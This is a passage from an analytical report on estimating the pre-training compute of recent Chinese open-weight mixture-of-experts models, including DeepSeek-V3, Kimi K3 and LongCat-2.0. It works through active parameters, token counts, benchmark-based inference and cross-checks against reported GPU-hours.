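| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 8 of 128 | 14.7 | 22 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 of 256 | 21.0 | 37 | 1.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 8 of 384 | 21.7 | 32.6 | 1.5 |
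| Kimi K3 | 16 of 896 | 50 | 104.2 | 2.1 |

The shortcut underestimates active parameters every time. Scaling it up by the ratios for the older models would have given an estimate of 75 to 88 billion active parameters for K3. That is closer than 50 or 65 billion but still too low, because Moonshot's design changes since K2 increased S.

An error of this size is within the factor of 3 that Epoch AI allows for a "Confident" estimate of training compute, but it is enough to reverse a conclusion about how Moonshot built K3. If K3 had 50 billion active parameters, its active count would be 1.5 times K2's, while its total count is 2.7 times K2's. That would suggest that Moonshot mainly added experts and used little more compute per token. The real active count is 3.2 times K2's, so compute per token grew faster than total parameters.

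### When the active count varies by token

For DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3, every token uses the same number of parameters. In Meituan's LongCat models, the number varies because some experts are "zero-computation experts", which return the token unchanged. Each time the router picks one, the token uses one fewer real expert in that layer. The rationale is that some tokens, such as punctuation, need less computation than others.

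The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* describes the first of these models, which has 560 billion total parameters. The router picks 12 experts per layer, of which about eight are real on average. Between 18.6 billion and 31.3 billion parameters are active per token, with an average of about 27 billion. These figures are consistent if a token at the lower end uses no real routed experts and one at the upper end uses 12 in every layer. Each of the 12 places then adds about 1.06 billion parameters across all layers, and eight of them bring the count from 18.6 billion to about 27 billion.

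Without a constraint, the model would have used the zero-computation experts too little, so Meituan had to keep the average number of real experts used per token from drifting. During training, the software compared how many tokens each real expert received with a target and adjusted the corrections to the router's scores. The average settled to within 1% of its target after about 20 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of the full run of more than 20 trillion. The number of real experts still varied widely between tokens, with a standard deviation of about three.

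Meituan also tested whether the variation improved predictions. It trained one smaller model that always used eight experts and about 6 billion parameters, and another that averaged eight experts but used between 4.2 billion and 7.0 billion parameters. The second model made better predictions throughout the comparison, with the same compute.

LongCat-2.0 uses the same method on a larger scale. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* gives a range of 33 billion to 56 billion active parameters, with an average of 48 billion. i-SCOOP's *LongCat 2.0 by Meituan pushes trillion-parameter models onto Chinese chips* gives the same figures. Both are secondary sources, but the layer sizes that ApX lists support them. With 38 layers and 50.3 million parameters per expert, 12 experts per layer total about 23 billion parameters, which matches the difference between 33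 billion and 56 billion. The average of 48 billion implies that a typical token uses about eight real experts out of 12, as in LongCat-Flash.

The 6ND estimate depends only on the average number of active parameters per token. A token that uses twice as many parameters takes twice as many operations, so multiplying the average by the number of tokens gives the same result as adding up the operations for each token. Using the midpoint of the range, 44.5 billion, would make the estimate 7% too low, because tokens use more than half of the 12 places on average.

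LongCat-2.0 also has an unusually large look-up block, which Meituan calls an N-gram Embedding. It has rows for sequences of up to five tokens, and the model combines the rows it looks up with the token's ordinary embedding. According to i-SCOOP, the block has 135 billion parameters, about 8% of the model. Processing each token involves reading only a few of these rows and doing almost no arithmetic with them.

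The 48 billion active parameters can't include this block, which is almost three times as large. An analyst who added it would get N = 183 billion and a compute estimate nearly four times too high. Meituan apparently chose the block because adding more experts had stopped helping. XYZ Labs reports that, with about 97% of the expert parameters already idle for any given token, adding another 135 billion parameters of experts brought almost no improvement. The block takes up memory, and Meituan had to develop a way to split it across chips, but this affects the hardware a run needs and not the number of operations.

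### What weights settle and what an announcement leaves open

Anyone with the weights and configuration file can work out the size of every matrix and which matrices each token uses. For most models, this determines N, the number of active parameters, to within a few per cent, and most of the remaining uncertainty is about embeddings. The count for DeepSeek-V3 came within 2% of the published figure, and the count for Kimi K3 matched the published figure to the first decimal place.

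Analysts can estimate training compute from an announcement alone only if it states the active parameter count. Meituan's card for LongCat-2.0 gave this count while the weights were still "coming soon". Outsiders could therefore make a reasonable estimate before the release, but they had to take the figure on trust. If the developer gives only the total and the expert ratio, as Moonshot did for K3, analysts have a lower bound on N and should present it as one.

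The released weights alone don't fully determine N for a model like LongCat-2.0. The configuration file can show the range of active parameters but not the average, which depends on the router's choices. An outsider could run the model on a large sample of text and count the real experts it uses, but the result would depend on the text, and the developer's training data is rarely available.

N may also have changed during training. Meituan first trained a model half the size of LongCat-Flash, then used its parameters to initialise the full model. The smaller model used fewer operations per token. The released files describe only the final architecture, so an analyst needs the technical report to find out whether there was such a stage and how long it lasted.

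Kimi K3's active parameter count, N, is now known precisely, at 104.2 billion. The 6ND rule therefore gives about 625 billion FLOP per token, excluding attention between tokens. Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens it trained the model on, so the total training compute is still uncertain.

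## Stated, ambiguous and missing token counts

Kimi K3 is an extreme case of a general weakness in these estimates. Analysts can check the active parameter count, N, against the released weights, but they rely on the developer for the token count, D. The main way to check D is to compare it with the developer's other statements, such as the length of the training run. If the D they use is half the true value, the compute estimate will also be half the true value, even if N is exact.

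A developer could state a false token count. More often the count is probably right but its meaning is unclear, because the developer has rounded it or included only some of the training stages that produced the weights.

### Tokens in the data and tokens processed

Developers often train on the same text more than once, so D can be larger than the number of tokens in their data. Epoch AI's version of the formula has an extra factor for the number of epochs, or passes through the data. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a study with dense Qwen3 models, likewise multiplies the length of the fine-tuning dataset by the number of epochs.

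Suppose a company has 10 trillion tokens of web pages and 2 trillion tokens of code and mathematics. It trains a model on the web pages once and on the code and mathematics three times. The dataset contains 12 trillion tokens, but the model processes 16 trillion. If the model has 37 billion active parameters, as DeepSeek-V3 does, the estimated training compute is 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP based on the dataset size and 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP based on the tokens processed.

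If a developer publishes the batch size and number of training steps, an analyst can calculate the tokens processed without knowing anything about the data. Epoch AI does this for the original Transformer, which trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, for a total of 7.5 billion tokens.

Moonshot's token counts for Kimi K2.5, a model it released in January 2026, must be tokens processed, because *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) lists them by training stage. Moonshot also set a maximum number of epochs for each data source, which suggests that it repeated some sources and not others. Z.ai's figure for GLM-5, a model from February 2026, is less clear. The company gives 28.5 trillion tokens as the amount of pre-training data. If that is the size of the dataset and Z.ai repeated parts of it, the run processed more than 28.5 trillion tokens.

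The amount of text in a token also varies between models. DeepSeek-V3 has a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens and Kimi K3 has one of about 160,000. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer tokens, so two companies that both report 15 trillion tokens may have used different amounts of text. The 6ND estimate needs no correction for this, because each model's compute depends on its own token count.

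### Rounding and lower bounds

The abstract of *DeepSeek-V4* gives a token count of "more than 32T" for both models in the series, as the model card does for V4-Pro. The introduction gives more exact counts of 32 trillion for V4-Flash and 33 trillion for V4-Pro. Using the abstract's 32 trillion for V4-Pro would underestimate its compute by 3%.

Meituan's figure of "more than 35 trillion" tokens for LongCat-2.0 is also a lower bound. The real count is unlikely to be much higher, because a company that had trained on 40 trillion tokens would probably have advertised that number. Moonshot has published two figures for the same run, 15.5 trillion tokens in *Kimi K2* and 15 trillion in the report on K2.5.

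These differences amount to only a few per cent. Leaving out an entire training stage can do far more damage.

### Kimi K2.5 and continued training

Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training K2 further on a mixture of text, images and video. The technical report describes K2.5 as "built upon Kimi K2" through joint pre-training on about 15 trillion tokens, almost as many as K2 had already processed.

An analyst who sees only "15 trillion tokens" could mistake it for K2.5's total pre-training token count. The table below adds up all the stages, using the 32 billion active parameters that Moonshot gives for both models.

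| Stage | Tokens | Parts that Moonshot trained | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2's pre-training | 15.5 trillion | Language model | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Vision encoder training | 1 trillion | Vision encoder | 0.01 × 10²⁴ |
| Joint pre-training | 15 trillion | Language model and vision encoder | 2.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Long-context training | 0.7 trillion | Language model and vision encoder | 0.1 × 10²⁴ |
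| Total | | | 6.0 × 10²⁴ |

Excluding post-training, producing K2.5's weights from scratch took about 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Moonshot used about half of that, 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, to turn K2 into K2.5. The larger figure is the right one for comparing K2.5 with a model trained in a single run, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The first row is slightly too high because joint pre-training started from what Moonshot calls a "near-end" checkpoint of K2, a copy of the weights saved shortly before the run finished. The report does not give the exact point. If K2 had processed 14 trillion tokens by then, the total would fall by about 5%.

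The second row shows why tokens from different stages can't always go into the same formula. A vision encoder is a network that converts images into vectors the language model can process alongside text. Moonshot trained K2.5's encoder on about 1 trillion tokens, with the encoder connected to Moonlight, a small language model with about 3 billion active parameters, instead of K2. Moonlight's parameters did not change, so each needed roughly 4 FLOP per token instead of 6. Including the encoder's own parameters, about 400 million, the total is about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. Multiplying the trillion tokens by K2's 32 billion active parameters and 6 FLOP would give 1.9 × 10²³, almost 14 times as much.

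In joint pre-training, by contrast, image tokens count fully, because the language model processes each one with the same matrices as a word, at 6 FLOP per active parameter. The proportion of images to text therefore has almost no effect on the estimate. Moonshot compared three training schedules with the same overall budget of text and image tokens, so all three would give the same D. It got the best results from mixing in 10% images from the start. The encoder does some extra work to convert each image into tokens, and for video it processes up to four frames for every one it passes on, but it is tiny compared with the language model.

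The long-context stage uses 500 billion tokens at a sequence length of 32,768, then 200 billion at 262,144. K2 has the same type of attention as DeepSeek-V3 but half as many heads, so its attention should take about half as much compute per token. If documents filled the full sequence length, attention would add about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly twice the compute from the parameters in this stage. This final 2% of K2.5's tokens could therefore account for around 6% of its pre-training compute.

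Epoch AI's rules could support either total. Its main compute figure includes the compute of any pre-trained model that a developer used as a component, but fine-tuning compute goes in a separate column. Epoch AI classes training as fine-tuning if the developer calls it that, or if it clearly uses a pre-trained model in a distinct phase. Moonshot calls its second run pre-training, which suggests a main figure of 6.0 × 10²⁴. But the run started from a pre-trained model, so it could instead count as fine-tuning, with about 3.0 × 10²⁴ in each column.

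Anyone adding up a company's training runs also has to avoid counting the same run twice. The 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for K2.5 already includes the 3.0 × 10²⁴ for K2, so adding the two figures overstates Moonshot's compute for these models by 50%. Model sizes alone don't reveal such overlaps. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) lists 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters for both DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from December 2025. Both descend from DeepSeek-V3, so V3's pre-training run accounts for most of the pre-training of all three.

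### Estimates for the main models

The next table applies the plain 6ND rule to the largest recent Chinese models with public weights, in order of release, along with two smaller ones for comparison.

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | 6ND estimate (FLOP) | Source of token count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek's technical report |
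| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22 | about 36 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | *Qwen3 Technical Report* |
| Kimi K2 | 32 | 15.5 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | *Kimi K2* |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32 | 15.5 + 15.7 | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | *Kimi K2.5* |
| GLM-5 | 40 | 28.5 | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | Z.ai |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 | 32 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 33 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| LongCat-2.0 | 48 | more than 35 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Meituan's model card |
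| Kimi K3 | 104.2 | not disclosed | 2.2 × 10²⁵ if 35 trillion | None |

GLM-5's active parameter count comes from *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), a medical study whose supplement lists the size of each model it tested. K2.5's token total leaves out the trillion tokens used to train only its vision encoder.

None of these figures includes the compute used for attention between tokens or for post-training. For DeepSeek-V3, using DeepSeek's own count of 250 billion FLOP per token would raise the estimate from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The 4% difference between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and LongCat-2.0 is therefore too small to show which model took more compute.

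Most of the increase in pre-training compute from DeepSeek's V3 to V4-Pro came from training on more tokens. V4-Pro used about three times as much compute as V3, with 1.3 times as many active parameters and 2.2 times as many tokens. Outsiders can confirm the parameter counts from the weights but have to trust DeepSeek on the token counts.

The compute estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October 2026, depends on where training started. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. If Moonshot removed it only from later stages, it could have started from K3, and the new model's total compute would include K3's. Removing the material from pre-training would have required a new run or a restart from an early checkpoint.

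### Kimi K3's missing count

Kimi K3's model card, launch post and technical report abstract don't give a token count. Tim Rots wrote an implementation of the model that follows the technical report closely and has 104.1 billion active parameters, almost exactly Moonshot's figure. Rots's outline of the report's pre-training section covers the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule, how Moonshot packed documents into sequences, and four stages of increasing context length, but it includes no token total.

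Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, borrows LongCat-2.0's 35 trillion tokens as a working assumption and arrives at about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The plain rule gives slightly less:

6 × 104.2 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

An allowance for attention could explain the difference of about 10%. Only 24 of K3's 93 layers use full attention, with 96 heads each. If each head takes as much compute as in DeepSeek-V3, attention adds about 18 billion FLOP per token at a context length of 8,192, the first of K3's four stages. That is less than 3% of the 625 billion FLOP per token that the parameters take. At one million tokens, the last stage, attention would add about 2.3 trillion FLOP per token, more than three times the parameter compute. Training on about 2% of the tokens at that length would bring the total to 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An exact estimate for K3 therefore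 needs the number of tokens in each stage, not just the total.

Each additional trillion tokens adds 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, so an error of ten trillion tokens in the total count, D, would change the estimate more than even a generous allowance for attention would.

| Assumed tokens | Reason for the assumption | 6ND estimate for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | About as many as K2 | 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
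| 35 trillion | As many as LongCat-2.0 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 50 trillion | As many per active parameter as K2 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Fifteen trillion tokens looks too low. Moonshot had already trained K2.5 on about 31 trillion in two runs, and the other large 2026 models in the table above were trained on between 28.5 trillion and just over 35 trillion. It would be odd for the company to triple its active parameters and then train on about half as much data as its competitors.

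The evidence favours a token count for K3 nearer 35 trillion than 50 trillion. Chinese developers don't seem to choose D in proportion to N. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on only 3% more tokens than V4-Flash, although V4-Pro has nearly four times as many active parameters. This suggests that the supply of good data limits D more than model size does. The argument for a higher count is that 35 trillion would give K3 only 336 training tokens per active parameter, fewer than any other model in the table of estimates. K2 had 484, and the same ratio would give K3 about 50 trillion.

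A reasonable estimate for K3's pre-training is therefore 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP or somewhat more. Both ends of the range from 15 trillion to 50 trillion tokens are within a factor of 3 of the central figure, which is the margin Epoch AI allows for a "Confident" estimate. But the central figure is based on how much data other companies typically use, so it can't be evidence that Moonshot used more or less than they did.

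### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

When a developer doesn't disclose D, analysts can try to infer compute from how good the model is. Epoch AI's staff collect models with known training compute and their scores on many benchmarks, which are standard tests of subjects such as science or programming. For each benchmark, they fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute, then find the compute at which the curve matches the score of the model in question. They check the method by leaving out some of the scores and testing whether the results still hold. They may also combine the result with information about how many chips the developer had.

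The procedure assumes that the unknown model turns compute into test scores about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curve. Epoch AI tries to ensure this by choosing similar models. For leading language models from 2024, it used only those at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. Similar models are harder to find when a developer has just changed its methods. Moonshot reports that K3's architecture, training and data make it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. If that is right, a curve fitted to models like K2 would overestimate K3's compute by about the same factor, giving 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 2.2 × 10²⁵.

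An analyst who had only benchmark scores would have ranked the training compute of DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V3.2 in the wrong order. Both inputs to the compute estimate are public for these models. V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while V3.2 took at least the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that went into V3. But according to *DeepSeek-V4*, the base version of V4-Flash, before any post-training, beat the base version of V3.2 on most benchmarks in the company's own tests.

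Post-training can distort the result further. At the end of July 2026, DeepSeek released an updated V4-Flash with the same architecture and size. Cunningham attributes its gains to additional post-training and reports that, according to DeepSeek, the updated model substantially outperforms the preview version of V4-Pro on several agent and coding benchmarks. Applied to those benchmarks, the procedure would rank V4-Flash above V4-Pro in pre-training compute, although V4-Pro took almost four times as much.

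Distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's outputs, causes a similar error. The student can gain abilities that the teacher needed a great deal of compute to learn, and an estimate based on the student's scores would then overstate the length of its training run.

High scores are also less informative about compute. Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both score 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. On a standard S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, raising a score by one point takes about four times as many orders of magnitude of compute at 93.5% as at 50%, so a small error in the score becomes a large error in the compute estimate. Averaging over many benchmarks reduces random errors, but it doesn't correct for a difference in efficiency that affects every benchmark.

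Estimates from benchmark scores can't be used to study efficiency because they are based on an assumed relationship between compute and scores. Epoch AI labels these estimates so researchers can exclude them from such analyses.

### Working back from the loss

Another approach uses the loss, the average error of the model's next-token predictions. Scaling laws predict the loss from N and D, so an analyst who knows N and measures the loss could in principle solve for D. The Chinchilla paper fitted this formula to its own models:

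Loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second shrinks as the model grows and the third as it processes more tokens. Rearranging the formula gives D:

D = (410.7 / (loss − 1.69 − 406.4 / N^0.34))^(1/0.28)

At the scale of recent models, the estimated token count is extremely sensitive to the measured loss. For a dense model with 104.2 billion parameters, the formula predicts a loss of about 1.847 after 15 trillion tokens and 1.823 after 50 trillion. Compute more than triples, but the loss falls by only 1.3%. An error of that size in the measured loss or the fitted constants would make it impossible to tell which of the plausible token counts for K3 is right.

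The fitted numbers are certain to be wrong for K3, because they come from dense models that Google DeepMind trained on its own data with its own vocabulary. A mixture of experts gets a lower loss than a dense model with the same active parameters, and better data or a better optimiser also lowers the loss. An analyst who used the formula unchanged would mistake these improvements for extra tokens.

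Post-training is another obstacle because it changes a model's predictions on ordinary text. The analyst therefore needs the weights from the end of pre-training, but for K2.5, Moonshot released the post-trained checkpoint. The method would work better if a developer published its own scaling law and the run's final loss, but a developer willing to publish those could just as easily publish the token count.

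### When the developer withholds the weights too

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing its weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). For such a model, an outsider can't calculate N from a configuration file or measure the loss on weights from the end of pre-training. That leaves benchmark scores, the company's announcements, and the speed and price of its online service. A fast, cheap service suggests few active parameters, but it could also reflect better chips, more efficient software or a price below cost.

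Earlier models in the family give some idea of the scale, though Kimi K3 shows how much a new model can differ from its predecessor. If an analyst thinks that such a model has 30 billion to 150 billion active parameters and was trained on 30 trillion to 60 trillion tokens, the 6ND rule gives a range of 5.4 × 10²⁴ to 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Public weights would remove the fivefold uncertainty about active parameters and leave only the twofold uncertainty about training tokens.

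Epoch AI usually gives its lowest confidence label, "Speculative", to estimates that rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for undisclosed figures. Its example is GPT-4, whose estimate relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. Qwen4-Max would belong in the same category unless Alibaba disclosed its size and token count, or reliable information emerged about the chips it trained on.

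## Checking an estimate against reported GPU-hours

If a developer reports how long its chips ran, an analyst can estimate training compute without relying on the token count, D, and compare the result with the 6ND estimate:

Training FLOP = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × MFU

Multiplying the first two terms gives the chip time, which some developers report directly in GPU-hours. The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's specifications. Outsiders usually have to guess the MFU, the share of that peak that goes into useful operations.

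Epoch AI works through the method for iGPT-L, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI reported roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning 2,500 days on one of Nvidia's V100 chips or the equivalent on several. It didn't give the number format, so Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, for which the V100 has a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s. With an assumed MFU of 30%, the estimate is:

2,500 × 86,400 × 125 trillion × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

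An MFU of 50%, the top of the usual range for large runs, would have given 1.35 × 10²² FLOP, two-thirds more.

### Why chips run below their peak

Chips fall short of their peak speed partly because they wait for data and for each other. Zhao and colleagues timed the parts of a DeepSeek-V3 training step on 2,048 H800s, and the whole step took 19.9 seconds.

About 10% of that time, 2.06 seconds, was idle time known as a "pipeline bubble". DeepSeek divides the model's layers among groups of chips that work like an assembly line. At the start of a step, the later groups have nothing to process yet, and some groups run out of work before the step ends. Updating the parameters took another 0.29 seconds. That left about 17.6 seconds for the forward and backward passes, during which the chips averaged 44% of their BF16 peak.

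Communication between chips is one reason they didn't go faster. V3's experts are spread across many chips, so each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. To comply with export rules, Nvidia cut the H800's connection to other chips in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers, but still had to assign up to 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to moving data.

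Hardware failures also waste chip time, because a crash can stop the whole run and force a restart from the last saved copy of the weights. An MFU measured over one uninterrupted step doesn't account for this lost time, so multiplying it by the chip time of a run with many crashes would overestimate the FLOP.

MFU also depends on which peak the developer divides by. The 39% that Zhao and colleagues report for V3 is relative to the H800's BF16 peak of about 989 trillion FLOP/s. The FP8 peak is twice as high, so dividing the same speed by it would give an MFU of less than 20%.

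### DeepSeek-V3's GPU-hours

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the GPU-hours for each training stage and multiplies them by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer contexts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

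The total became famous as the cost of V3, though it leaves out earlier research and experiments.

The 6ND estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP covers only pre-training, so the chip time has to be the pre-training figure too:

2.664 million hours × 3,600 ≈ 9.6 × 10⁹ GPU-seconds

3.3 × 10²⁴ / 9.6 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip

This is 35% of the BF16 peak, four percentage points below the MFU that Zhao and colleagues report. The difference arises because the estimate leaves out attention between tokens. DeepSeek's figure of 250 billion FLOP per token includes attention, and using that figure raises the calculated speed to 3.86 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 39% of the peak.

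An analyst who knew only the type of chip and the 2.664 million GPU-hours could have estimated the training compute by assuming an MFU. An MFU between 30% and 50% of the BF16 peak gives 2.8 × 10²⁴ to 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a range that includes both the simple and the corrected estimate. Applying the same percentages to the FP8 peak gives 5.7 × 10²⁴ to 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a range entirely above both estimates.

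*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to predict that training V3 took 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, 10% below DeepSeek's total. The predicted cost is only $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's figure, because the paper assumes much cheaper computing. Some of the agreement on GPU-hours is luck, because the paper gets its token count of 13.4 trillion by assuming 20 tokens for each of V3's total parameters. That is close to the actual count for V3, but the same rule would give 4.7 trillion tokens for Qwen3-235B-A22B, which Alibaba trained on about 36 trillion.

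### Comparison with other training runs

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) contrasts V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours with the 30.84 million that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, 11 times V3's active count, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, almost the same number as DeepSeek used for V3. The difference in active parameters therefore roughly accounts for the elevenfold difference in GPU-hours, even though the models are of similar quality.

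The next table adds Apertus-70B, a dense Swiss model whose chip time and token count appear in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments. The H800, H100 and H200 have the same peak BF16 speed, so the speeds achieved on them are directly comparable.

| Model | 6ND estimate (FLOP) | Reported GPU-hours | FLOP/s per chip | Share of BF16 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.664 million (H800) | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 35% |
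| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 30.84 million (H100) | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | 33% |
| Apertus-70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | about 6 million (H200) | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 29% |

DeepSeek's chips therefore did about as many useful operations per hour as Meta's. That is a respectable but not extraordinary result for a mixture-of-experts model trained on chips with slower connections, and FP8 helped. V3 needed so few GPU-hours mainly because each token uses so few parameters, which anyone can confirm from the weights.

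Few Chinese developers publish enough data for this check. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 2,016 H800s for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, which has 47 billion active parameters, but no training time or token count. If the run lasted between one and four months at an MFU of 30% to 50%, it used between 1.6 × 10²⁴ and 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which corresponds to about 5 trillion to 37 trillion tokens. For MiniMax-M1, the paper's table gives GPU-hours only for reinforcement learning.

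Total GPU-hours can't reliably replace a missing token count either. OpenAI reported 2.1 million H100-hours for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has about 5 billion active parameters. At an MFU of 30% to 50%, that would be enough to pre-train the model on 75 trillion to 125 trillion tokens. The true number is probably much lower. Reinforcement learning may have taken up much of the time, and MFU may also be lower for a model with so few active parameters.

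### LongCat-2.0 and its unnamed chips

LongCat-2.0 is harder to check because Meituan hasn't named the chips it used to train the model. The next table compares the inputs available for the two models.

| Input | DeepSeek-V3 | LongCat-2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion, disclosed | About 48 billion on average, disclosed |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion, disclosed | More than 35 trillion, disclosed |
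| Type of chip | H800, disclosed | Inferred from memory size |
| Number of chips | 2,048, disclosed | More than 50,000, disclosed |
| Chip time | 2.664 million GPU-hours, disclosed | "Millions", in conflicting units; Cunningham estimates 1.7 million accelerator-days |
| MFU | 39% of BF16 peak, disclosed | 30%, assumed |
| Share of time spent making progress | Not disclosed | 40% to 75%, assumed |

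Cunningham starts from the 6ND estimate of 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP and works out how long the cluster would have needed. The base case is about 1.7 million accelerator-days, or roughly 33 days on 50,000 chips. This shows that a cluster of the size Meituan describes could have done the work in a reasonable time. It can't confirm the token count, because that count is an input to the calculation.

The assumed MFU comes from Huawei, which reported 30% for a run of its Pangu Ultra model on roughly 6,000 Ascend processors. Meituan's cluster was about eight times as large, and larger clusters tend to lose more time to communication. Failures and restarts also add uncertainty. The estimated length of the run varies by a factor of almost two across Cunningham's range for productive time.

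The type of chip is also an inference. In its launch post, Meituan writes that its accelerators have "significantly less per-device memory than an H800 (80 GB)". Cunningham takes this to rule out Huawei's Ascend 910C (128 GB) and the newer 950 series (at least 112 GB). That leaves the Ascend 910B (64 GB) or a similar Chinese chip.

Others think it was the 910C. XYZ Labs says they base this on clues that include 64 gigabytes of memory per die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. A 910C contains two dies, so the memory figure fits both readings if Meituan counts each die as a separate accelerator. The 50,000 accelerators would then be only 25,000 packaged chips. Neither Meituan nor Huawei has confirmed either reading.

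Meituan's statements about chip time conflict. A copy of the model card from before the weights came out gives the figure as "millions of accelerator-hours". The software company eesel, reviewing the model in August 2026, quotes the card as giving "millions of accelerator-days", 24 times as much. The compute estimate helps determine which unit is right. If the run took 2 million accelerator-hours, each chip averaged 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, well above even the H800's BF16 peak. At 9 million hours, each chip would have needed to run nearly as fast as DeepSeek's H800s, and 50,000 chips would have finished in about a week. Two million accelerator-days would mean 40 days on 50,000 chips at about 6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s each. Hours would be possible only if "millions" meant tens of millions.

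A second-hand summary also suggests that the reported figure is in days. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026) gives a pre-training time of "more than a month" on over 50,000 chips. However, Tabbit marks its summary as unverified, and Cunningham writes that Meituan hasn't disclosed the duration. XYZ Labs also reports second-hand that MFU was over 30%. Even if both figures are right, they are too vague to test the token count closely.

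Meituan's previous large model makes the claimed speed more believable. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report*, the company trained it on more than 20 trillion tokens within 30 days. The model has about 27 billion active parameters, so training took at least 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the cluster averaged about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Training LongCat-2.0 in 33 days would have required a little under three times that speed.

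### What agreement between the two methods proves

This check would reveal a false token count unless the developer also misreported the GPU-hours or the chips ran at an unusual speed. For DeepSeek-V3, suppose the 2.664 million GPU-hours are correct and the MFU was between 30% and 50% of the BF16 peak. At 250 billion FLOP per token, the run would have processed between 11 trillion and 19 trillion tokens. If DeepSeek had used 30 trillion, its chips would have averaged 79% of the BF16 peak. FP8 makes that speed physically possible, but it is twice the speed in DeepSeek's published measurements, so those would also have to be false.

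The check is weaker against a developer that exaggerates its token count. If V3 had really processed only 7.4 trillion tokens in the same time, its MFU would have been about 20%. That would be low for a run of this kind, but software problems or frequent crashes could explain it.

This check fails if a developer changes the token count and the GPU-hours by the same factor. Suppose a company trains on 30 trillion tokens in 5.4 million GPU-hours but reports 15 trillion tokens and 2.7 million GPU-hours. The implied MFU is the same for the true and the false figures. A company that wanted to make its training look cheap would have a reason to understate both numbers.

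DeepSeek may have calculated its reported GPU-hours by multiplying a rounded rate by the token count, instead of adding up the hours its chips were in use. The V3 report gives a rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and 180,000 × 14.8 is exactly the reported total of 2,664,000. The speed in the later hardware paper supports this. At 272.8 billion tokens a day, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54.3 days, or 2.667 million GPU-hours on 2,048 chips, so the reported total leaves no time for crashes or restarts. The V3 report describes training as very stable, with no need to return to an earlier copy of the weights, but hardware failures can interrupt even a stable run.

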